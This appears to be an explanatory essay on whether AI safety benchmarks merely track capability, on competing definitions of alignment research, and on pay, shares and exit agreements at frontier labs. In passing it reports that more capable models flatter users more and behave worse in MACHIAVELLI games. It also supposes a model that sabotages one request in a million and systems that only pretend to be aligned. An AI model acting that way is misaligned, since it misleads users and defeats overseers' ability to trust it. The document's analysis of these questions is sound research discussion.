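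Hendrycks later supplied the idea for *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability.

### From a table of scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 open chat models on twelve capability benchmarks in subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that its units would not affect its weight. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's value on this sum, the first principal component, is its capability score. The scores ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for the much larger Mixtral 8x22B. The capability score accounted for 71 per cent of the variation across the twelve benchmarks.

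The last step was to rank the models by capability score, rank them again by a safety benchmark, and compare the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. The result is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

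Here are five invented models, with two capability tests and two safety tests. A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses a model's safety training.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Honesty | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −2.0 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 0.0 | 55 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 20 | −0.5 | 45 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 30 | 0.5 | 50 | 40 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 2.0 | 70 | 70 |

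Model E is 1.41 standard deviations above average in both knowledge and maths. When there are only two tests and their scores rise together, the first principal component gives each a weight of 0.71, so E's capability score is 0.71 × (1.41 + 1.41), or 2.0.

Ranked from weakest to strongest in general ability, the models are A, C, B, D, E. On honesty, the order is A, C, D, B, E. Only B and D swap places, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/120 = 0.9. On jailbreak resistance, the order is D, C, A, E, B. The squared differences add up to 18, and the correlation is 0.1. Ren and colleagues would conclude that the honesty test mostly measures capability and the jailbreak test measures something else.

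For comparison, they note that the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. Their own capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. They call any correlation below 0.4 low.

### What the real models showed

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The table shows a selection, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

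| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in oversight research) | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Graduate-level science (used in oversight research) | GPQA | 0.78 |
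| Treating social groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −0.31 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

More capable models knew more about ethics and weapons, but they behaved worse in the adventure games and flattered users more. Ren and colleagues suspect that scores on tests of moral knowledge correlate with capability, unlike scores on tests of moral behaviour, but they warn against relying on that rule without measuring the correlation. Their paper lists, under the heading "dubious", arguments for and against working on most of the fields of safety research it covers. They found that such arguments poorly predicted the correlations between safety benchmarks and capability.

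How researchers score a test can matter as much as what it tests. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Many people measure this with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. Lower scores are better. A model that is always 60 per cent confident and is right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A model that is always 90 per cent confident and is right 80 per cent of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of 0.17 because it is more accurate.

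Among the real chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. Root mean squared calibration error, which leaves out the part of the Brier score that rewards accuracy, had a correlation of only 0.20. A company could truthfully report that its new model had a better Brier score and still mislead readers about its calibration.

Even within one benchmark, TruthfulQA, the correlation with general ability depends heavily on which test format and scoring rule researchers choose. The correlation is 0.81 when models pick an answer from a list. When models write their own answers and a judge marks only whether these are true, it falls to 0.33, since a model can avoid falsehoods by saying that it has no comment. It rises to 0.73 when the answers must also be informative.

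Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who makes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that researchers design benchmarks on which scale alone does not raise scores. They also want developers who have not made differential progress to stop claiming that their models are safer. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanied the paper, advises researchers to "focus on safety problems that aren't solved with scale."

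### What a correlation leaves open

Suppose the developer of model D in the invented example makes the model more honest. Its honesty score rises from 50 to 65, while its knowledge and maths scores stay the same. The gain is purely in safety, but D now ranks fourth on honesty, as it does on capability. The two rankings therefore match exactly, and the correlation rises from 0.9 to 1. This makes the benchmark look more like a capability test, even though the developer's work had no effect on capability.

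The correlation between safety benchmark scores and general ability describes a group of models, so it can't be used to classify a particular piece of research. Preference scores track capability across models, yet raters preferred a small InstructGPT model, trained with RLHF, to the much larger GPT-3. To judge a project, researchers would have to measure a model's safety and capability before and after applying the project's method.

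Ren and colleagues considered a norm of this kind but doubted it would last. Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers have a strong reason to raise the score by training a more capable model. Early research on whether image classifiers cope with corrupted pictures used metrics that controlled for general accuracy, but later work gradually stopped using them. This is a good reason to distrust a company's headline score for a new model.

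Ren and colleagues claim that many methods for scalable oversight are repackaged capability work, partly because scores on GPQA and QuALITY correlate highly with general ability. But GPQA's questions were made hard so that researchers could study how people could get truthful answers from a system that knows more than they do. Such an experiment is concerned with how often the person ends up right, whereas Ren and colleagues measured how often the model does. A stronger reason for their claim is that researchers increasingly use "scalable oversight" to describe work on improving models' mathematics.

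A property can also improve with scale and still matter for safety. Ren and colleagues reply that if larger models will fix a problem anyway, safety researchers should spend their time on problems that will remain. That is sensible advice if larger models fix the problem early enough and fully enough, but a rank correlation can't show whether they will. In the example, the correlation for honesty would be the same whether E scored 56 or 99. The team also looked at how steeply scores rise with capability, which helps, but even a steep rise may stop short of what safety requires.

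A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good either, as they acknowledge. A benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would have a correlation near zero. WMDP's correlation, at −0.88, is as strong as that of ETHICS, but negative. Nobody can use WMDP to present a larger model as a safety advance, but the models that know the least get the best scores.

The choice of models may matter most. The 26 models in the main study ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, and differences in general ability show up easily in such a mixed group. The range is much narrower for a customer choosing between two leading models.

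Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested AI agents on several benchmarks and found that the correlation between safety scores and general ability can change with the set of models and the scoring method. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Among the first nine models, the share of harmless records correctly cleared had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. It was 0.71 for the same 20 models when their scores were the average of their success rates on harmless and unsafe records.

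They had also seen an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and a benchmark of harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 with seven models but 0.02 with 18. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Ren and colleagues had 26 models, which is still a small sample, and many came from the same few families.

Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar scores on knowledge tests could differ a good deal in safety, depending on who had developed them. They ran each model only once per benchmark and call the analysis exploratory. If the finding holds up, developers' choices affect safety in ways that a capability score doesn't capture.

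### Whether the pattern holds for newer models

Most of the models in the 2024 study are now obsolete. Desai, Truong and colleagues ran a broader test in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), with 56 benchmarks and 53 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They compared benchmarks with one another instead of computing a capability score. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The main findings held separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after it.

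Refusal benchmarks, which test whether a model turns down harmful requests, behaved differently. Models that scored well on them tended to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, which penalise a model for turning down harmless requests. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found the same trade-off in up to 192 models. Two members of that team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. On eight benchmarks, a single underlying "safety" factor explained 47 per cent of the differences between models, while three factors (strictness of refusal, truthfulness and handling of contextual harm) explained 77 per cent. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness, so a company could accurately report progress on one while the other got worse.

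Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same format resembled each other more than benchmarks on the same subject did, so a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures something distinct. Tests in which an AI judge marks free-form answers grouped together, and a multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests. Capability benchmarks mostly have a fixed right answer, while jailbreak tests usually need a judge, so a low correlation between them may come partly from how they are marked.

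*One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that a single number, the first principal component, accounts for 79 per cent of the variation across twelve capability benchmarks for frontier AI. The study adds that several separate abilities would produce the same pattern if they all improved together over time.

Safety scores could rise with general capability because both improve over time. Suppose every company adopts better honesty training each year while also building larger models. The newest models will be both the most capable and the most honest, so an honesty benchmark will correlate strongly with capability even though the honesty came from safety work. Ren and colleagues also correlated safety scores with training compute as a second check, but compute grows over time too, so this check doesn't rule out the problem. Comparing models released in the same month, or versions of one model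 with and without the honesty training, would better separate the effects of safety work from those of capability.

The link between ethics benchmarks and capability therefore also holds in models released after those Ren and colleagues studied, though its cause remains uncertain. The link is less clear for bias, because the three main bias benchmarks in their study had low correlations with capability.

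### Who chooses the benchmark

A company that trains a more capable model each year can expect its scores on ETHICS or TruthfulQA to rise without any safety work. If it publishes those scores, it looks responsible without any extra effort. Ren and colleagues expect this temptation to be strongest when the public or regulators are pressing the company. They see a similar temptation for researchers who apply for safety grants.

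They also describe "safety by association", in which readers accept a paper as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher wrote it. They say some of these papers would pass for ordinary capabilities work with a different framing and different authors. All of this can happen without anyone meaning to mislead. They proposed these explanations but did not test them.

Their most specific charge concerns BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. In one of its ambiguous questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Other BBQ questions, included for comparison, supply the missing information, so they mainly test reading comprehension. Scores on these questions correlated with capability at 0.77, against −0.37 for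 the ambiguous ones.

Ren and colleagues say Google DeepMind was mistaken to report results on the BBQ questions with full information as a safety metric for its Gemma models. They do not say that the company chose those questions to make its models look good. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was often the only measure of bias reported in commercial model releases. In their data, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

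The companies had an interest in using a measure like this, but that doesn't show that the interest led them to choose BBQ. BBQ is well known, a computer can mark it cheaply, and a shared test makes models easy to compare. A company without that interest might have chosen it for the same reasons.

Records of unpublished results would be better evidence. Suppose a company ran ten safety benchmarks on a new model, five of which track capability, and published four. If it picked the four at random, there would be a 1 in 42 chance that all of them track capability. If this happened with several models in a row, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The company might still have picked the benchmarks because they were well known, if the best-known ones also tend to track capability. Outsiders can't calculate these odds because they see only the four published results.

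Ren and colleagues had interests of their own. Hendrycks, one of the team, helped to create many of the benchmarks they judged, including ETHICS and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are hard for image classifiers. ImageNet-A had a 0.98 correlation with general accuracy, while MACHIAVELLI, WMDP and HarmBench, which he also worked on, did well, so the method did not simply favour its inventors. But the paper ends by calling alignment theory, a rival way of choosing research topics, "a counterproductive paradigm" for machine-learning safety, which correlations between benchmarks can't establish. The team released its code, so readers who suspect that the choice of models or benchmarks tilted the results can change either and run the analysis again.

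## Attempts to define alignment research

Ren and colleagues measured how closely safety benchmarks track general ability, but they started from benchmarks that others had already labeled as safety benchmarks, so someone still has to decide what counts as safety or alignment research. People in the field have proposed several definitions, and the same project can meet one but not another.

One team at an AI company might train an AI critic to point out mistakes in another model's answers, so that human reviewers can judge work they could hardly check alone. This is a kind of scalable oversight. Another team might do robustness training, collecting jailbreaks and other inputs designed to make a model misbehave and training the model to withstand them.

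In the field's early years, it mattered little how such projects were classified. Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that MIRI hardly used the idea of advancing alignment faster than capabilities to choose its research. In 2015, Nate Soares of MIRI said the institute was guided by asking what it still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler. Ngo thinks the comparison with capabilities became important later, under the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and tends to justify research by its consequences.

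### Objections to the distinction

An AI system is often called aligned if it does what its user or programmer intends. A chess programmer intends the program to win, so a version that wins more games is more capable and, by this definition, also better aligned. Leike's definition better separates alignment from capability in chess, because a weak program that plays as well as it can is aligned even when it loses. Language models, however, can often do more than they show, so under Leike's definition any training that gets more out of the same model counts as alignment research.

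Some people reply that the distinction was clear until the meaning of "alignment" changed. They say that alignment research, in the strict sense, means finding methods that will keep working when AI is far more capable than any person or institution. Very little work fits this definition. *PSA*, a 2026 post, names only the Alignment Research Center (which is pursuing an idea of Christiano's), probably a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independent researchers. It classes much of the safety community's other work, such as evaluations, risk assessments and policy, as indirect.

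One reader asked why the Alignment Research Center's speculative work on explaining neural networks counted as alignment research when work that builds on existing interpretability methods did not. The reader also thought that people who make today's models more honest learn a good deal about scalable oversight. The strict definition is clear in principle, but applying it means predicting which of today's methods will still work on far more capable systems. Nobody can yet test whether a critic model would help people check a system far cleverer than they are, so whether it counts as alignment research depends on how optimistic the judge is.

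Many methods also improve both safety and capabilities. OpenAI's AI critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. Such critics may catch a model misbehaving, and they also give the company better data for training the next model. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, show that work that improves capabilities can also improve safety. Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large general dataset, makes it more accurate but also more robust and easier to monitor. An agent that predicts the world better can do more, and may also cause fewer accidents. Marks thinks this overlap is basically inevitable, since many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults and fixing them helps the products sell.

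Ngo argued in 2024 that the terms "aligned" and "capable" work well for describing AI systems but poorly for describing research. It makes sense to call a system capable but misaligned, but a research finding can't be classified this way because its effects depend on how people use it. The best findings also tend to spread furthest from where they began. Darwin, for example, studied barnacles and finches and arrived at principles that apply to all life. Some alignment researchers want a method for extracting all the knowledge in a model, so that it can't hide anything from them. The same method might extract new science from AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which may have learned things about protein folding that no human knows.

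Ngo also pointed out that most machine-learning research improves performance on some narrow task and does little for either alignment or general capabilities. Counting everyone outside alignment as a capabilities researcher is therefore misleading, which weakens both headcount arguments that readers made about publishing interpretability research.

A single project can also lower one risk and raise another. For example, robustness training that makes a model reliably refuse to explain how to make a biological weapon also lets the company decide which political opinions the model will express, and makes that decision harder for users to get around. In *What just happened?*, Ngo complains that Anthropic's early work on "harmless" assistants was largely about this kind of control. Its main examples of harm involved gender bias, calling mentally ill people "crazy" and opinions on gay marriage,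 and he thinks it merged alignment research with ideological control. A commenter wondered whether companies were using milder material, such as pornography, to practise methods they would later need for requests about weapons. That may well have been their reason, but the methods still give companies the power that Ngo worries about.

Finally, a commenter on Ngo's 2024 proposal wanted to define alignment research by the researcher's goal, as work done mainly to make AI aligned. He argued that researchers can judge their own goals more easily than the distant effects of their work, and that people usually say what their goals are. He meant the definition for advising researchers on what to do, rather than for judging them.

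Ngo answered that some of the people who scale up models at Anthropic probably do so to study alignment, so their work would qualify. He also gave the example of Chris Olah, a founder of Anthropic's interpretability research. Ngo thought Olah had done more for alignment than almost anyone, yet a person could read all of Olah's papers without learning whether alignment was his main motive. Under the commenter's definition, Ngo said, grants would go to people who knew the right things to say. Another participant, who had the same published papers to go on, thought Olah's work was approximately irrelevant to alignment.

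Defining research by its goals works particularly badly when the researcher has a conflict of interest. A researcher who owns shares in her lab may sincerely want to make AI safe, but motivated reasoning affects her estimate of what her project will do. If the project is classified only by her goal, that estimate is never tested.

### Requiring little or no gain in capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose measuring a method's effects instead. They count accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems among general capabilities. They say researchers should test whether a method advances its safety goal, and then whether it can be used to improve general capabilities. If it does both, the effect on overall safety is unclear, because a more intelligent model could avoid more mistakes or do more damage. At a minimum, they want safety research to improve the balance between safety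 and capabilities. They say more cautious researchers should aim for roughly no gain in capabilities.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, which means detecting when an input is unlike the model's training data. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this, so a researcher could raise the safety score just by building a better classifier. But Hendrycks and Mazeika show that some methods improve anomaly detection without making the classifier more accurate, and they recommend work of that kind. By the same reasoning, they advise people who study truthfulness to work on calibration and honesty rather than accuracy.

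Robustness training can satisfy even the cautious version of this rule. A project would do so if it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 30 to 10 per cent while the model's scores in science and programming stayed the same.

The critic is harder to classify. Suppose it raises the share of errors that reviewers catch from 90 to 95 per cent. The underlying model scores 60 on a programming test both before and after, so the team accurately reports no gain in capabilities. But the rule covers whether the method *can* be used to raise capabilities, and the report leaves out the critic's most profitable use, which is helping to correct answers for training. If the company trains the model on those answers and its programming score rises to 66, the critic fails the cautious version of the rule.

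Whether the critic improves the balance depends on the units. The share of errors caught rose by about 6 per cent and the programming score by 10 per cent, so capabilities gained more. But Hendrycks and Mazeika also have a measure of reliability, which counts the nines in a success rate *p*:

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

A rate of 90 per cent is one nine, and 99.99 per cent is four. On this scale, the critic takes reviewers from 1 to 1.3 nines (90 to 95 per cent), a gain of 30 per cent, so safety gained more than capabilities. The proposal for a safety-capabilities ratio describes it only loosely and doesn't specify units. A researcher who wants the project to pass could therefore choose to count in nines and defend that choice respectably.

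Guessing which topics are free of capability gains is also risky. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested that researchers teach models lasting moral considerations instead of users' preferences, because users prefer smarter models. Two years later, Ren's team, which included Hendrycks, found that scores on the ETHICS benchmark correlated with general ability about as closely as scores on a benchmark of users' preferences did. This suggests that researchers should measure how closely a topic's benchmarks track general ability before they recommend the topic, though it doesn't show that teaching ethics makes a model more capable.

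The cautious version might also stop too much research. Ngo once argued that alignment researchers would never get anything done if they had to show that their work had no capabilities externalities, just as renewable energy researchers would get nowhere if they could emit no carbon. Hendrycks and Mazeika did not propose a ban. They expected capabilities to be necessary eventually, and warned against setting safety and capabilities researchers against each other. But they thought safety researchers could leave general progress to others, since many neglected safety problems could be studied without it.

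### Ngo's grid

In 2024, Ngo proposed classifying research by how people do it, because its effects are so hard to predict. One axis runs from a focus on average performance to a focus on the worst case. A model that handles 999,999 requests in a million perfectly and sabotages the other performs extremely well on average, but alignment researchers care about the sabotage. Ngo compared worst-case research to computer security, which needs different skills from ordinary software engineering and tends to get neglected unless it is some team's main job.

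The other axis runs from engineering, which tries to make things work, to science, which tries to understand them. Ngo further divided science into behaviourist research, which studies what models do, and cognitivist research, which studies what goes on inside them. He thought cognitivist research mattered more, because people can't reliably work out a system's motives from its behaviour.

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
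|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| **Behaviourist science** | Science of training methods | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| **Cognitivist science** | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

AI control means stopping a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means to have goals and make decisions. Ngo defined alignment research as work near the bottom right of the grid and capabilities research as work near the top left.

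Scalable oversight sits in the middle of the grid and robustness training in the top right corner, so the two projects from the start of this section are each equally far from the alignment and capabilities ends. The grid does separate RLHF, which lies nearer to capabilities, from mechanistic interpretability, which lies nearer to alignment.

Ngo said that the exact placement of each field was subjective. He put robustness under engineering because its best methods were mostly improvised fixes. A robustness team that wanted a better classification could describe its next project, perhaps sincerely, as an investigation of why jailbreaks work on models.

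One researcher who replied to Ngo wanted to separate precision from robustness, arguing that work can aim at the worst case and still be too vague to guarantee anything. The researcher saw some of Christiano's work as a good start of this kind that would eventually have to become precise. The researcher also asked how soon anyone could use a result. Someone assembling a dangerous machine should add the parts that make it dangerous last, so theory that nobody can yet build with is safer to develop first. Both example projects do badly on this test, since a company can use a critic or a more robust model immediately. But the researcher doubted there was still time to be so careful about the order.

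### Rating each risk separately

Another reply to Ngo proposed rating research by its effect on each risk and benefit, and perhaps giving the high-status title of "safety research" to work that rated better than most. The commenter used scalable oversight as an example. More accurate feedback makes an AI system less likely to learn the wrong goals, but it also makes AI more profitable, which could bring forward misuse, arms races and systems that only pretend to be aligned.

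Robustness training would get different ratings. It makes misuse harder but does little to show whether the model has the right goals. It may also speed up releases. One commenter on *What just happened?* argued that lawsuits and regulators limit how destructive a product a company can ship, so making the current model behave is often what allows the company to release it and start on the next.

This proposal describes the two projects best, because it records good and bad effects separately instead of combining them under one label. It also makes one kind of bias easier to spot, since a researcher who fills in the entry for misuse but not the one for arms races leaves a visible gap. But somebody still has to weigh the entries to decide whether the project should go ahead, and people disagree greatly about the weights. Those who think alignment is very hard tend to see most existing research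 as useless or harmful, while those closer to ordinary machine learning see value in much more of it.

### Giving up the term

By August 2026, Ngo had stopped trying to fix the distinction. He wrote in *What just happened?* that the term "alignment research" had become too corrupted to serve as a rallying cry, and that "AI safety" was even worse and now mainly described a social group. He still thinks the alignment problem is real and that people close to the alignment community make most of the progress on it, but he no longer wants to promote the whole field or defer to its consensus about which research helps.

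Ngo offers norms for individuals instead of a definition. People should choose as though they were also choosing for many others in a similar position, which would make them slower to join a race on the grounds that they are the good guys. They should also state the beliefs behind a decision and say when these change, as Ngo wanted Amodei to do. He wants individuals to do this in their own names, because nobody in particular has to answer for a group statement. As an example, he states his own belief that research is reliably valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and honest people do it, and readers can now check whether he sticks to it.

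The norm about stating beliefs works quite well for the critic. Ngo expects most scalable oversight to work well enough to produce training data for today's models but not to supervise much more capable ones. Marks thinks oversight will matter because future safety work will include many tasks that nobody can score automatically, such as investigating an incident and reporting on it accurately. Researchers could test these views by giving reviewers a critic and having them check work from steadily stronger models. If the reviewers missed more errors as the models got stronger, that would count against Marks's view. He and Ngo could agree on this test without agreeing on what to call the research.

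In the comments, Ngo proposed his most controversial norm, which is to treat any appeal to a counterfactual that is very hard to check as rationalisation by default. He would exempt people who have shown enough integrity that others can be confident they would report an employer's misconduct or publicly oppose a boss's harmful research plan.

The main objection came from the commenter who feared that such a norm would rule out many good strategies. They accepted that rationalisation is probably not rare, but preferred a field where people do their best to reason about consequences, and thought Ngo's norm would demand too much conformity. Ngo replied that capabilities researchers respond much the same way to warnings about AI, conceding each point, saying they can't see what else to do, and going back to work. He said it was the alignment community's job to find an alternative "or else to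 go sit on a beach somewhere." The commenter thought that would be a net loss, because the community's good work outweighs the harm.

The comparison with capabilities researchers doesn't answer the objection. The commenter's reason for carrying on was that the work does more good than harm, and Ngo admits that he can't show otherwise. Some default assumption is also unavoidable, because anyone deciding whether to start the critic project has to guess what would happen if they didn't, even if they decide to stay out of it.

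Another commenter accepted Ngo's worry but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. The commenter argued that people who distrust their own reasoning should rely more on standard methods that others can check, such as conventional economics and empirical tests. The commenter mentioned the Calvinists, who believed that human nature was thoroughly corrupt and therefore read the Bible systematically and literally. On this view, Ngo's reliance on integrity and scientific taste leaves more room for rationalisation. The exemption for people of proven integrity makes the verdict on an argument depend on who is making it, which is what Ngo disliked about defining alignment research by the researcher's goals.

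Marks agrees with Ngo that the distinction between alignment and capabilities doesn't match any real division in the subject. Anyone who studies one will keep running into questions about the other. Somebody who wants to know why a model lies, for example, may first have to find out how it stores facts. Marks says that alignment researchers try to respect the distinction anyway, many by avoiding such questions and others by pursuing them but keeping the results secret. He thinks both habits make for bad science.

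Ngo replied that he doesn't want to restrict questions either, so the criticism applies more to the cautious version of Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule. Hendrycks and Mazeika could say that other people will supply the capable models. Those models would give safety researchers something to study, but having them would not show researchers how models store facts.

### Whether a better definition would reduce bias

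Interests can influence how research is classified more easily when the category is vague. The critic counts as alignment research under Leike's definition, fails the cautious rule against capability gains and falls in the middle of Ngo's grid. A company that has promised computing power to safety research can use Leike's definition to count the critic toward that promise. It doesn't have to misreport anything, and its staff may never notice that they chose the definition after choosing the project.

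Teams and companies can game a precise definition. Under a rule against capability gains, a team can run only the capability tests that its method doesn't affect. A company can also divide the work, so that the safety team builds a critic model and truthfully reports no gain, and a product team trains on the critic's corrected answers a month later. The more precise the rule, the more it rewards such arrangements. A strict rule also excludes useful projects that an honest judge with more discretion would have accepted.

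People who propose definitions also have interests, and their own work tends to rate well under their definitions. Leike worked on InstructGPT, which is clearly alignment research under his definition. Hendrycks and Mazeika had published on anomaly detection before they used it as their model of good safety work. Ngo's grid places agent foundations, now his main research area, nearest to pure alignment. This pattern could reflect bias, but it could also arise because people work on what they think matters most. Ngo says he started out doing very different research and gradually came round to agent foundations. If so, his opinion may have led him to the work.

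The timing of a definition may matter more than its wording. Before the critic project began, a lab could commit in writing to specific capability tests, and to also testing a model trained on the corrected answers. The team would then have much less freedom to find a flattering result. Someone outside the team would have to choose the tests, because the team already has a fair idea of which scores the critic will improve.

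## Pay, shares and exit agreements at the labs

A team that builds an AI critic has several reasons to want it classified as safety work, including money if the team works at a frontier lab. Outsiders had to guess how much money until October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and had to describe in the filing how it pays its staff.

### Salary, options and vesting

Lab employees get a salary and a stake in the company, usually as options or restricted stock units. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price the company fixes when it grants the option, so it is worth whatever the share has gained since. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once the employee has met certain conditions, such as staying for some years. Gaining ownership of these promised shares over time is called vesting. An employee who leaves normally loses whatever hasn't vested.

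Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) gives one example of a vesting schedule. In 2024 Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, received 14 million options at $1.30 a share. A quarter vested after a year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three years. A researcher who joined on the same terms with a hundredth as many options would keep none of them if she resigned after eleven months. After twelve months she would have 35,000 vested options, worth $2.9 million before tax at Anthropic's IPO price of $83 a share. Each further month would add about $238,000, so three months of vesting would bring her more than Rao's 2025 salary of $706,250.

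An employee with unvested shares has an interest in keeping her job as well as in the share price, so she has a reason not to annoy anyone who could dismiss her. Her vested shares should remain hers whatever her boss thinks of her, though their value still depends on the company's.

Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so companies sometimes arrange a tender offer, in which a buyer purchases shares from staff at a set price. Anthropic completed one in April 2026 for about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, or $4.66 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Sellers received less than a third of the price at which the shares listed seven months later, so any who sold to be more impartial gave up a lot of money.

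### What lab staff own in 2026

Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) values the outstanding options and stock units at $232.5 billion at the listing price, or nearly $44 million per employee. That figure does not subtract tax or the cost of exercising the options, which is roughly $1 million per employee. Some of the options may belong to former employees.

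An average is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds, since people who joined early hold far more. Hill.com, a firm that tracks shares in private companies, estimated that about 5,100 employees held more than $1 million at the listing price, 2,800 held more than $10 million and 600 held more than $100 million. Tiền Phong's *Công ty lên sàn chứng khoán* relays these estimates from CNN. The firm's founder, Andrew Benson, said that very few people leave Anthropic because they know what leaving would cost them.

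Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering ever. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that the price fell below $83 at one point, then climbed to 45 per cent above that level by early December. Most holders must wait up to 180 days before they can sell freely, although employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day. A researcher who wants to end her conflict of interest by selling all her shares may therefore have to wait until spring 2027.

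Outside shareholders can't vote Anthropic's leaders out. The seven founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the vote, and a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. This protects the company's decisions from shareholders who want it to move faster, but its employees can still care about the share price.

OpenAI filed for a listing in June 2026 and hoped to complete it that year, but now aims for the first half of 2027. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that in early December the company was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Its staff are therefore nearing the point when bad press could cost them the most money.

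### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an unusually harsh agreement. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from telling anyone that this ban existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose shares that had already vested. Documents that Piper published later also let OpenAI exclude former staff from tender offers, which is nearly as bad as losing the shares when a company is private.

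Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, had resigned in April and refused to sign its exit agreement. He expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, which was most of his family's wealth. After Piper's first article, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anybody's vested shares, and that he had not known about the clause allowing it to do so and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. It also said it would not cancel their shares, and Kokotajlo kept his.

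The agreements affected what people said after they had made up their minds, so they could work without changing anyone's beliefs. They also made the evidence available to everyone else less reliable. Suppose ten worried researchers leave and nine of them sign. The public hears one critic and, not knowing there was anything to sign, takes the silence of the other nine as a sign that he is eccentric.

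In June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, counts seven former and four current OpenAI employees, and one former and one current Google DeepMind employee. The signatories included Kokotajlo; Hilton and Saunders, who had both worked on WebGPT; and Nanda from DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously.

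The letter's signers asked AI companies not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism. They also asked companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators, to support open criticism as long as it revealed no trade secrets, and not to retaliate against people who went public after official channels had failed them. The signers argued that because government oversight was so weak, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

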